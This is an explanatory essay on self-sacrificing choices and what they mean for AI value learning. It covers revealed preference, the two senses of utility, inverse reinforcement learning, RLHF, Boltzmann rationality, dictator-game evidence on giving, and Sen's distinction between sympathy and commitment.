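# Choices against self-interest as values for an AI to optimise

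## What is a choice against self-interest, and how do machines learn values from choices?

A choice against self-interest leaves the chooser worse off than another available option would have. Self-interest here means a person's own welfare, or how well their life goes for them, which is narrower than everything they care about. When the person also chooses freely and knows what they will give up, the choice is a self-sacrifice. Sacrifices range from giving away a few dollars to donating a kidney to a stranger. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how to describe this behaviour. The disagreement now matters in practice because many AI systems learn what people value from their choices, and the usual methods assume that a choice comes close to maximising some function.

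Suppose a woman called Ana can keep ten dollars, or she can keep six and a stranger gets twelve. She faces this choice many times, with a new stranger each time, and nine times in ten she gives up the four dollars.

That record does not settle why she gives. Several quite different explanations fit it:

- Ana may feel glad when someone else gains. The economist Amartya Sen calls this sympathy, though the gladness need not be her aim, as Peacock argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (2019).
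- She may think that sharing is the right thing to do, whether or not it makes her feel better. Sen's word for acting on a reason of this kind is commitment.
- She may have a habit of sharing and never compare the two options.
- Someone may be watching, and she would like that person to think well of her.
- She may have resolved to keep the money for the rent and then given in when the moment came, which philosophers call weakness of will.
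- She may have misread the instructions and believe that the twelve dollars are coming to her.

Whether Ana sacrifices anything depends on why she gave. If praise is worth more to her than four dollars, giving was the better option for her and she gave up nothing on balance. If she misread the instructions, she ended up worse off but made no sacrifice, because she did not know what she was choosing. Giving out of duty is the clearest case of sacrifice. Habit is harder to classify, since a habitual gift may leave her worse off without her ever having weighed the cost. Such a gift is a non-optimised choice, meaning one that a person makes without looking for the best option, and much ordinary decency is probably like this.

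### Two meanings of "utility"

Much of the trouble in describing Ana comes from the word "utility". In plain English it means usefulness, and Broome (1999), in *'Utility'*, traces how its meaning changed. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used it for an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. W. S. Jevons brought the term into economics in the 1870s, and later economists used it for the benefit itself, so that a person's utility was her own good.

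The word "utility" later gained a technical meaning as well. In modern economic theory, as Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. The function gives each option a number, and one option's number is higher than another's exactly when the person prefers it. Welfare is not part of the definition. If Ana prefers giving, then giving gets the higher number, whether she gives from love, from duty or to show off.

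Confusing the two meanings of "utility" makes every act seem selfish. Someone could argue that Ana chose to give, so giving had the higher utility for her, and that because a person's utility is her own good, Ana gave for her own good. By the same reasoning, she would have acted for her own good if she had thrown the ten dollars in a river. The mistake is that the first premise, that giving had the higher utility, is true only in the technical sense of the word, while the second, that a person's utility is her own good, is true only in the older sense.

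Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, called this "definitional egoism". When a person chooses one thing over another, an observer declares that she has revealed a preference for the thing she chose, and defines her personal utility as a number that represents that preference. As long as your choices are consistent, Sen wrote, "you will appear to be maximizing your own utility" whatever your motives. He noted that the move was old, since Joseph Butler had argued against it in sermons in the 1720s.

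The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives two cases that show the problem with defining self-interest as the satisfaction of all one's preferences. One soldier throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him. Another pushes somebody else onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want to do, so under this definition they are equally selfish, which hardly anyone believes. The definition also means that egoism is no longer the claim egoists wanted to make, an empirical one about human motives that evidence could refute.

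The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues ran a series of experiments on people who felt strong empathy for someone in need, testing the selfish explanations of their helping one at a time. If these people helped only to stop their own distress, they should have helped less when given an easier way to stop it, but they did not. They also helped no less when they thought nobody would know, as they should have if they were trying to avoid disapproval. Letting them believe that few others had volunteered, which should have lowered the guilt of refusing, did not reduce helping either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry judges these results very bad news for the view that people ultimately aim only at their own welfare. It allows for some minor objections, for instance that people may not have believed that leaving the room would end their distress. The results also bear less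 on people who give from duty or habit, since Batson's subjects were moved by empathy.

Specialists make a subtler version of the same mistake. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, she can be treated as maximising the expected value of a utility function. Some economists, including John Harsanyi, took that function to measure how well off she is. Broome points out that this implies one unit of benefit for certain is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none. That may be right, and Broome thinks there is a serious argument for it, but it does not follow from the theorem. Kenneth Arrow had already objected in 1951 that the theorem gives the utility scale no special ethical standing.

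People don't always prefer what is better for them, because they also have preferences about other people, justice, traditions and moral ideas, and they act on these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences concludes that one cannot tie preference tightly to both welfare and choice. Anyone who learns preferences from choices has tied preference to choice, and so cannot assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer.

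### From choices to numbers

Revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer attributes to a person based on her choices. In the simplest case, if Ana chooses giving when she could have chosen keeping, then giving ranks at least as high as keeping for her. Economists adopted the idea partly to avoid speculating about mental states, and some still hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Others, whom a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls mentalists, reply that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so choices can at most be evidence of preferences. On the pattern view, the only fact about Ana's preference is that she mostly gives, while mentalists hold that there is also a fact about why she does.

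From a ranking, the observer can write down a utility function, which can include benefits to other people. In CORE Econ's *Social preferences*, a student called Zoë wins £200 and decides how much to share with her flatmate. If only her own money adds to her utility, she keeps all £200. If her flatmate's money adds to it as well, her best split might be £140 for herself and £60 for the flatmate. Economists call this altruism and can describe it with the same theory.

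Ana's choices are harder to fit than Zoë's in one respect, because she keeps the money one time in ten. Sen observed that under the strict version of revealed preference, when someone chooses one thing over another and then promptly does the opposite, the theorist has to conclude that she is inconsistent or that her preferences have changed. Neither conclusion seems sensible for someone who gives nine times in ten. Machine learning researchers deal with this by treating choices as probabilistic.

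### How machines learn from choices

In machine learning, the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which gives each state or action a score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and the system finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the highest total score over time. This works well when the designer can specify the score, but nobody knows how to write a reward function for driving considerately or giving good advice.

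Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a record of somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000), an early statement of the problem, presents algorithms for extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. A large set of reward functions will make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty the paper encountered and the field still faces. The paper uses rules of thumb to pick among them, such as favouring the function that most sharply separates what the person did from the alternatives. The inferred function may therefore differ from the one the person really has, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns.

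Developers of language models mostly use ratings instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a reward model on many such comparisons to assign a number to any response, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that get high numbers. The raters are not acting on their own behalf in the way Ana is, but RLHF likewise uses choices between options to infer scores that would explain those choices.

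Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made that common structure explicit. They treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, in which the person approximately maximises reward. The options are the two responses on the screen when the person gives a rating, and everything the person could have done instead when they give a demonstration. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it running. They point out that nobody observes the set of options behind a demonstration, and that a wrong guess about it can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

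### Boltzmann rationality

What remains is to say what "approximately" means. The standard answer is Boltzmann rationality, which *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the most popular model of random choice in reward inference. It takes its name from a distribution in statistical physics. The probability that a person makes choice $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(c))$$

where $U(c)$ is the utility of the choice and the sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so that one divides by the total over all the options to get probabilities that add up to one. Better options are exponentially more likely. The parameter $\beta$ (beta) sets how reliably the person picks them: at zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes ever closer to always taking the best.

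Suppose now that only Ana's own money counts, so that keeping has a utility of 10 and giving has a utility of 6, and suppose that beta is 0.5. Then

$$P(\text{give}) = \frac{e^{0.5 \times 6}}{e^{0.5 \times 6} + e^{0.5 \times 10}} = \frac{20.1}{20.1 + 148.4} \approx 0.12$$

The model predicts that Ana will give 12 percent of the time. She gives 90 percent of the time.

Changing beta does not help. The predicted chance that Ana gives falls below 2 percent with beta at 1 and rises to 50 percent, its maximum, with beta at zero. So noise cannot explain why she gives so often if she cares only about her own money. What a learning system infers from her choices depends on which reward functions its designers let it consider. In the scheme that Jeon and colleagues describe, the system starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and raises or lowers it according to how well that candidate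 predicted each choice. For someone who cares only about her own money, with beta at 0.5, the chance of exactly nine gifts in ten rounds is about four in a hundred million. If the candidates include functions that also count the stranger's dollars, one of those will soon become the most probable. If they do not, the system can do no better than set beta to zero and treat Ana as choosing at random, which is a very poor description of someone so regular.

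The formula also treats any departure from the best option as an error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as a model of a person's inability to optimise the true reward. In RLHF, developers usually fix beta at a single value. Horter, Markham and colleagues object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) that this treats every departure as uniform random noise, when many human errors run in a consistent direction. They propose using a language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowering beta for the suspect ones. This makes the model of error more realistic, but it still treats departures from the reward function as errors.

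The formula also has a more generous reading, because Jeon and colleagues derive it for a satisficer, someone who settles for an option that is good enough. If all we know is that a satisficer's choices come on average within some margin of the best, the Boltzmann distribution assumes the least beyond that, and a wider margin means a lower beta. So the formula does not require Ana to calculate anything, but it does require a "best" that her choices can fall short of. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that this is enough, because people act for reasons, and they think a utility function alone cannot capture everything those reasons contain. They use "preferentist" for the broader outlook that treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and makes satisfying them the goal of AI.

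Ana's case raises three questions about that outlook. Can a utility function represent choices like hers, including those people make from duty or without looking for the best option? If so, could a machine infer the right function from her behaviour, given that sympathy, habit and a misread instruction might each produce the same nine gifts in ten? And if it could, should anyone want the machine to optimise that function?

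## Can a utility function describe people who give at their own cost?

Ana's ten choices are too alike to test whether a utility function fits her. She faces the same two options every time, so an observer could always say that she likes them equally. A test has to vary the price of giving, so that some of her choices could contradict others. Economists run such tests with the dictator game, in which a "dictator" divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it. On average, dictators in these experiments give away 20 to 30 percent.

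### The test for a consistent giver

Suppose a student gets 40 tokens to divide with another person in each of two rounds. In the first round, each token she keeps earns her 3 points and each token she passes earns the other person 1. In the second round, these values swap. She passes 35 tokens in the first round and only 5 in the second, even though passing a token in the second round loses her fewer points and gives the other person more. She earns 15 points and the other person earns 35 in the first round, and the reverse in the second.

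These two choices contradict each other. In the first round she could have kept 13 tokens, giving 39 and 27, which is better for both people than 35 and 15. Since she chose 15 and 35, she must rank it above 35 and 15. In the second round she could have kept 27 tokens, giving 27 and 39, which is better for both people than 15 and 35. Since she chose 35 and 15, she must rank it above 15 and 35. No function that rises with both payoffs can produce this pair of choices.

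The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through a longer chain of choices. Write $x^t$ for the pair of payoffs a person chooses in round $t$, and $p^t$ for the prices in that round, meaning the number of tokens that a point costs for each person. Her choice reveals $x^t$ to be at least as good as any $x$ she could have afforded, which is any $x$ with $p^t \cdot x \le p^t \cdot x^t$. If a chain of such comparisons leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$, write $x^t \mathrel{R} x^s$. The axiom is then

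$$x^t \mathrel{R} x^s \;\Rightarrow\; p^s \cdot x^s \le p^s \cdot x^t .$$

In words, if her choices rank $x^t$ at least as high as $x^s$, then $x^t$ must not have been cheaper than $x^s$ in the round when she chose $x^s$. The student with the tokens violates this condition, because each result she chose cost 40 tokens in the round when she chose it, and the other result would have cost about 27.

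Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is all one needs. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem, a person's choices could have come from maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if they satisfy GARP. The budgets have to be linear, as they are when each token has a fixed value. One half of the proof is the argument just given about the student. For the other half, if the data satisfy GARP, one can find a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for every round such that $u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ for all pairs of rounds. The function

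$$U(x) = \min_t \left[\, u_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \,\right]$$

then gives each chosen result at least as high a number as anything else the person could have afforded. The recipe uses only prices and choices, so it works equally well for groceries and for gifts.

### Andreoni and Miller's experiment

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied the test to 176 students from economics courses. Each student divided tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student, under eight budgets in the first four sessions and eleven in the fifth. The token values in the example above come from two of those budgets. Depending on the budget, giving the other student one point meant giving up between a quarter of a point and four points. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random.

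The students gave more when they had to give up less for each point the other person received. With 40 tokens to divide, they passed an average of 8.0 when giving the other person one point meant losing three of their own, and 12.8 when it meant losing a third of a point. When they lost one point for each point they gave, they gave away 23 percent, close to what earlier dictator games had found. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment and its influence, Eckel (2021) describes transfers as responding to price and endowment much as purchases do.

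Of the 176 students, 18 violated at least one of the revealed preference axioms. For 14 of them, an arbitrarily small change in one or more choices would have removed the violations. Andreoni and Miller measured severity by how much the budgets had to shrink for the violations to disappear, and treated an index below 0.95 as serious. Three students scored below 0.95, the lowest at 0.83. For the other 98 percent, a well-behaved utility function over the two payoffs could account for the choices, exactly or very nearly.

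Almost everyone may pass a test because it is easy. To check, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random along each budget line. With eight budgets, 78 percent violated the axioms, and with eleven, 95 percent did. They also built artificial subjects by drawing each choice from those that real students had made on the same budget, and 76 percent of these failed with eight budgets. So students whose choices matched this overall distribution, but who had no stable ranking of their own, would usually have failed. A single student's pass is weaker evidence of a stable ranking, since about one in five random choosers also passes with eight budgets.

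In some comparisons, people's choices about giving look more consistent than their choices as consumers. Andreoni and Miller cite an experiment by Reinhard Sippel in which 95 percent of subjects violated GARP when choosing among eight goods, including Coca-Cola and video games. But eight goods leave far more room for inconsistency than two payoffs, so the contrast does not show that people have clearer preferences about giving than about consumer goods.

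The students were consistent in different ways. Three simple functions fitted 43 percent of them exactly, where $x_s$ is the dictator's own payoff and $x_o$ the other person's:

- Forty students kept everything, as if maximising $U = x_s$.
- Twenty-five always equalised the two payoffs, as if maximising $U = \min(x_s, x_o)$, which counts only the smaller payoff.
- Eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, as if maximising the total, $U = x_s + x_o$.

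Andreoni and Miller sorted the remaining students by which of these patterns they came closest to. Altogether 47 percent were nearest to selfishness, 30 percent to equalising and 22 percent to maximising the total. For the inexact cases they estimated a more flexible function,

$$U = \left( a\, x_s^{\rho} + (1-a)\, x_o^{\rho} \right)^{1/\rho},$$

in which $a$ is the weight on one's own payoff and $\rho$ governs how readily the person trades one payoff for the other. The estimated $a$ was 0.76 for the nearly selfish group, 0.65 for the near-equalisers and 0.58 for those close to maximising the total. Using the exact and estimated functions together, Andreoni and Miller predicted that between 6 and 22 percent of choices in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment would be cooperative. The actual figure was 20 percent.

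In the fifth session, 34 students also faced decisions in which the division of tokens was fixed and they chose only how much a token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. A student might hold 10 tokens while the other person held 130. At ten cents each, she would earn \$1 and the other person \$13. If she lowered the value to six cents, she would earn 60 cents and the other person \$7.80, so she would be paying to make a stranger poorer. Eight of the 34 (23 percent) lowered the value at least once, mostly when they stood to earn less than the other person. Andreoni and Miller call their preferences non-monotonic, meaning that they did not always prefer more money for everyone. The choices of four of the eight still fitted a regular ranking, such as one that places very unequal outcomes lower, but no such ranking could fit the choices of the other four.

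### Formulas for caring about others

Economists have proposed several functions to describe such people in general. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's formula, leaving aside the terms for reciprocity, mixes the three types that Andreoni and Miller found:

$$U = (1-\lambda)\,x_s + \lambda\left[\,\delta \min(x_s, x_o) + (1-\delta)(x_s + x_o)\,\right].$$

The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight a person puts on the common good relative to their own payoff, and $\delta$ (delta) divides that weight between helping the worse-off person and raising the total payoff. A person whose $\lambda$ is zero is selfish.

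Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, start from a dislike of inequality. For two people their formula is

$$U = x_s - \alpha \max(x_o - x_s,\, 0) - \beta \max(x_s - x_o,\, 0),$$

where $\alpha$ (alpha) measures how much the person minds being behind and $\beta$ (beta) how much she minds being ahead. This beta has nothing to do with the one in the Boltzmann formula. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so $\alpha \ge \beta \ge 0$, and that $\beta$ is below 1, so nobody burns their own money just to reduce a lead. Jason Collins rearranges the formula to show the weights it places on each person. When she is ahead, the other person's payoff has a weight of $\beta$ and her own $1-\beta$. When she is behind, the other person's payoff has a negative weight, $-\alpha$.

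James Andreoni's theory of warm glow adds a term for the pleasure of having given. In its simplest form, $U = x_s + w(g)$, where $g$ is the size of the gift and $w$ is what the glow is worth to the giver in dollars. This form leaves out the gift's effect on the recipient. Andreoni's fuller version, impure altruism, includes both the glow and concern for the recipient.

These formulas make different predictions about Ana's choice. She can have \$10 while the stranger gets nothing, or \$6 while the stranger gets \$12. Under inequality aversion, keeping is worth $10 - 10\beta$ and giving is worth $6 - 6\alpha$, because the gift leaves her \$6 behind. She would give only if $10\beta - 6\alpha$ exceeded 4. But $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, so this is at most $4\beta$, which is less than 4, and she keeps the money for all permitted parameter values. Under the Charness and Rabin formula,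 keeping is worth $10 - 10\lambda\delta$ and giving is worth $6 + 12\lambda - 12\lambda\delta$, so she gives once $\lambda$ passes a threshold between a third and two fifths, depending on $\delta$. Under pure warm glow, she gives if the glow is worth more than the \$4 it costs her.

The predictions change if the stranger receives only the \$4 that Ana gives up:

| Formula | Ana gives if the stranger gets \$12 | Ana gives if the stranger gets \$4 |
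|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | never | $\beta > 0.5$ |
| Charness and Rabin | $\lambda(6-\delta) > 2$ | $\lambda(1+\delta) > 1$ |
| Warm glow | $w(4) > 4$ | $w(4) > 4$ |

Cutting the stranger's gain from \$12 to \$4 makes an inequality-averse Ana more willing to give, because giving no longer leaves her with less than the stranger. It makes a Charness and Rabin type less willing and doesn't affect a pure glow-seeker. An observer can therefore learn something about what kind of giver Ana is by varying the stakes. Researchers have since fitted formulas of this kind to the choices of language models. All three formulas depend only on who gets how much and how much the dictator gave, but several experiments suggest that dictators also care about other things.

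### Paying to leave

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 dictators to divide \$10 in whole dollars. After the dictators had decided, but before the receivers had heard about the game, the experimenters offered each dictator the option to take \$9 and leave instead. The receiver would then get nothing and never learn there had been money to share.

A dictator who cares only about payoffs should refuse the offer of \$9 to leave. A selfish dictator does better by keeping all \$10, and one who cares about the receiver does better by keeping \$9 and handing over \$1. Under inequality aversion, for example, leaving is worth $9(1-\beta)$, which is always less than the $10(1-\beta)$ from keeping everything. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators took the \$9.

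People seem to have taken the exit because the receiver would otherwise know about the game. In a second study, Dana and colleagues compared the same game with a private version, in which the receiver would get any gift as an unexplained addition to a payment for other tasks. Nine of 21 people left the ordinary game, but only one of 24 left the private one. If people had taken the exit because the experimenter seemed to want them to, or because it relieved them of a decision, they should have left the private game too.

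Dana and colleagues suggest putting that thought into the utility function. Adapting a model of tipping by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg, they write

$$U = X - m - k\,|\mu - m|,$$

where $X$ is the money available, $m$ is the gift, $\mu$ (mu) is what the dictator thinks the receiver expects from her, and $k$ is how much she minds falling short of it. (They use a different letter for $k$.) Suppose she thinks the receiver expects \$5. If $k$ is above 1, she gives the full \$5 and ends up with a utility of 5. If it is below 1, she gives nothing and ends up with $10 - 5k$. Leaving brings the expectation down to zero and is worth 9, so she leaves whenever $k$ is above 0.2. The model thus covers a group that looks odd at first, dictators who give nothing and still pay a dollar to get away. There were three of them among the 18 who had kept everything in the two ordinary games.

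But the same model predicts that everyone who gave \$5 for this reason will leave, and only 17 of the 43 dictators who had first chosen to give something in the ordinary games did. In the private game, where no receiver could be disappointed, 13 of 24 still gave. The average gift was \$1.79, against \$2.67 in the comparison game, a difference too small to be statistically significant in groups of this size. Dana and colleagues do not doubt that some people care about others' welfare, but their evidence suggests that not every gift comes from that concern. Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber likewise found that fewer people share when they can avoid the sharing game.

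### Choosing not to know

A dictator can also stay in the game and avoid finding out what her choice does. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the standard experiment on this in 2007. The dictator got \$6 from option A and \$5 from option B. In the plain version, the other person got \$1 from A and \$5 from B, and 74 percent of dictators gave up a dollar to choose B. In the other version, a coin toss had already decided whether the other person's payoffs stayed the same or were swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both. The dictator could click a button to find out which, for free.

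A dictator who would give up \$1 to bring the other person \$4 has good reason to click and find out whether their interests conflict. If they do, she can choose B, and if they don't, she can choose A and give up nothing. The information is useless only to a dictator who would choose A in any case. Judging by the plain version, about a quarter of people would do so, yet 44 percent did not look. Among dictators whose interests conflicted with the other person's, the share choosing the generous option fell from 74 percent in the plain version to 37 percent when they had to click to find out.

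Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, worried that dictators might stay ignorant just to avoid the small effort of clicking a button. They instead gave dictators two folders, one that revealed the payoffs and one that did not, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had done what. Even so, the generous share fell from 78 to 22 percent when dictators could choose not to look, and 53 percent stayed ignorant. The experiment had only 27 dictators, so the exact figures are unreliable, but *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, covers 6,531 participants. It finds that 40 percent avoid easily obtainable information about how their choice affects others, and that altruistic choices are 15.6 percentage points less common when people can avoid this information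 than when they are given it.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates of ignorance from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies of the game, and 45 percent overall. In one experiment the rate dropped sharply when people had to choose ignorance actively, and fell further when the information appeared by default. Some studies, including work with Norwegian samples, found no effect. Inattention may explain a sizable part of the ignorance, and a few people seem to avoid the information because it might tempt them to be less generous. The 40 percent therefore cannot be read as the share of people who are looking for an excuse. A function of payoffs still has trouble describing people who would share if they were told how their choice affects the other person, but who do not ask.

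### What else was on offer

In the third group of experiments, the dictators know everything and cannot leave, and the experimenter changes only the list of options. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave each player \$5 and each dictator another \$5, any part of which the dictator could pass on. Seventeen of 24 dictators, or 71 percent, gave something. When List gave other dictators the added option of taking a dollar from the other player, the share who gave fell to 35 percent. It was 10 percent when dictators could take up to \$5.

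Suppose a dictator's utility is highest when she gives \$1 and falls steadily as she gives more or less than that. She should still give \$1 when she is also allowed to take money, because taking is worse for her than giving nothing, which she has already rejected. But so many people stopped giving that the available options seem to affect what a gift means. List's reading is that people sense they ought to give when giving nothing is the most selfish option, but can give nothing and still feel fairly decent once taking is possible. This is menu dependence, in which the ranking of two options changes with what else is on offer.

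Where the money came from also made a difference. In a final treatment, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour, and the dictators could again take up to \$5. Only 6 percent gave, but 66 percent neither gave nor took, and far fewer people took money than when it had been a windfall. A record of gifts alone would make these dictators look the most selfish of all, because it would miss the restraint they showed in mostly leaving other people's earnings alone.

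Later experiments have also found that fewer people give when they have the option to take, though the size of the drop varies. In a 2013 replication by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, the share who gave fell from 74 to 34 percent. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, found a drop from 64 to 42 percent among students in Brno, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. Dictators thought recipients expected to gain about 25 units of the experimental currency (roughly one euro) when there were no taking options, and to lose 17 when there were. This fits Dana and colleagues' account that people try to meet expectations, and it helps explain how a longer menu could change what people do.

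Abraham and Krčál suspected that the game was too artificial, since few people in ordinary life receive a windfall to share with a stranger who never asked for anything. In half of their treatments, recipients first decided whether to enter the game, much as someone decides whether to ask for help. In these treatments, the share of dictators who gave fell only from 50 to 43 percent when taking was possible. This is weak evidence that concern for others is stable enough to measure, because each treatment had fewer than 40 dictators and a direct test found no statistically significant difference in the effect of taking options with and without voluntary entry.

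### What a consistent record proves

These results are compatible with Andreoni and Miller's. In their experiment, the prices changed and nearly everything else stayed the same. Every student knew that the recipient would learn of the game, nobody could leave, and taking was impossible. Andreoni and Miller recognised this limit and wrote the more general function as $u(x_s, x_o; \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ (gamma) stands for features of the situation such as anonymity or how the experimenter frames the decision. Their test shows that most people rank payoffs consistently while $\gamma$ is fixed. If $\gamma$ changes, the ranking can change too. Similarly, in CORE Econ's example, Zoë might share her lottery winnings and still be entirely self-interested about her student budget.

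Theorists can keep a single utility function by adding whatever turns out to matter, such as the receiver's expectations, what the dictator knows, or the rest of the menu. This is legitimate, and the formula with $\mu$ in it implied something that could have proved false, namely that people would stop leaving once receivers were kept uninformed. But to identify the function, an observer then needs to know what Ana believed and what she could have done instead, as well as who got how much. And if theorists may add a new term after every surprise, the claim that some function fits becomes increasingly hard to refute.

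A utility function can describe someone's giving even if the giving is not good for them. When Andreoni and Miller ask whether altruistic behaviour is "indeed self-interested", they mean only whether a well-behaved preference ordering can express it.

Two people might both divide \$10 evenly with a stranger, and keep equalising payoffs whatever the price of giving, for different reasons. One likes the stranger to have a fair share, while the other hates the thought of the stranger expecting \$5 and not getting it. Their choices would be identical, satisfy GARP perfectly and fit the utility function $\min(x_s, x_o)$. But if each were offered \$9 to leave without the stranger knowing, only the second would accept. An AI that inferred from the second person's earlier choices that she values equal shares, and found her more chances to share, would be giving her something she would pay to avoid.

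## Can acting from duty be described as following a preference?

Suppose Ana would be happier keeping the ten dollars but believes that she ought to share, and she shares. An economist who writes down a utility function for her has to say that she preferred sharing. In "Rational Fools", Sen objected to using a single ranking to represent what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks she should do. Ana chooses to share and thinks she should, but keeping the money would be better for her.

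*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) divides Sen's argument into three steps: people often act from commitment; rational choice theory, as most economists interpret it, cannot accommodate such action; and we therefore need a theory of rationality that can. Sen's best-known critics accept that commitment is important but argue that the standard theory can accommodate it.

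### Sympathy and commitment

Sen used the example of torture to distinguish sympathy from commitment. If hearing about the torture of strangers makes you ill, your concern for them is sympathy. If it leaves you no worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen thought that acting from sympathy was in one sense egoistic, since someone who suffers at other people's pain helps herself by relieving it. According to Peacock, this requires that the action benefit both someone else and the person who does it, and that she would not have done it without the prospect of benefit to herself.

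Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that you believe will leave you worse off than an available alternative would. That excludes the case of Ana's misread instructions, because the definition depends on the result she expected. But it also excludes people whose duty happens to suit them. Someone who would feel terrible remorse at breaking a promise may be better off keeping it, yet keep it only because she promised. So Sen widened the definition to include anyone who would have made the same choice even if it had not been the best one for her. Commitment then depends on a person's reason for choosing, and as Peacock points out, she may expect her choice to be the best thing for her, the worst, or anything in between.

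This is how commitment separates choice from welfare. An economist can allow for sympathy by broadening his view of what makes Ana better off, and still assume that she picks whatever is best for her. Once he allows for commitment, he can't conclude anything about her welfare from her choice to share. Sen called such choices counterpreferential, though he did not much mind whether economists used "preference" for what a person chooses or for what is better for her, as long as they did not use it for both at once.

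Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. This annoys the first boy. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. Sen comments that the first boy would indeed have lost nothing if sympathy had been behind his hypothetical choice, since he would have been glad to see the other boy with the large apple. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small one from commitment.

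Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows what commitment is. Peacock interprets the first boy as following a norm, in which case he may be angry mostly because the other boy broke it. Either way, a ranking of who gets which apple cannot describe the first boy, because he ends up with the small apple whoever chooses but minds only when the other boy does the choosing.

Sen thought that commitment rarely matters when people buy things for themselves, apart from the occasional boycott, but that it matters a great deal for voting, for how hard people work when nobody can check, and for ordinary honesty. To show what life would be like without commitment, he imagined a stranger asking a local man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter for him on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and check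 for valuables.

### Acting on someone else's goal

In the 1980s Sen separated three assumptions that economists tend to run together when they describe people as self-interested. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, sets them out:

- *Self-centred welfare*: how well off a person is depends only on what she herself consumes.
- *Self-welfare goal*: her only goal is her own welfare.
- *Self-goal choice*: she always chooses so as to advance her own goals, whatever they may be.

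If Ana shares because she enjoys strangers' pleasure, her welfare is not self-centred, but she may still be aiming only at her own welfare. If she shares because fair treatment of strangers is one of her goals, she is aiming at something besides her own welfare, but she is still pursuing her own goals. Economists can describe both cases with the formulas they use for dictator games. In Charness and Rabin's formula, for instance, the weight $\lambda$ on the common good can represent either motive.

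Sen also rejected the assumption of self-goal choice. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, holds that a person can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even if those goals include concern for others. In one of his examples, an aeroplane passenger in a window seat would like to keep the shade up, but his neighbour asks him to lower it so that the neighbour can see his computer game. The passenger lowers the shade, even though he thinks the game is silly and has no wish to promote it.

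The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two kinds of commitment. A goal-modifying commitment changes a person's goals. If Ana used to care only about her own payoff, $x_s$, and comes to care about the stranger's payoff, $x_o$, as well, her utility function might change from $U = x_s$ to $U = x_s + \lambda x_o$. She still picks whatever ranks highest by her own function. A goal-displacing commitment leaves her goals unchanged, but she acts on someone else's. Her own function is still $U$, but she picks the option that ranks highest by another function, $V$, which may belong to her neighbour, her family or her country. An observer could fit $V$ to her choices, but $V$ would not describe what she wants.

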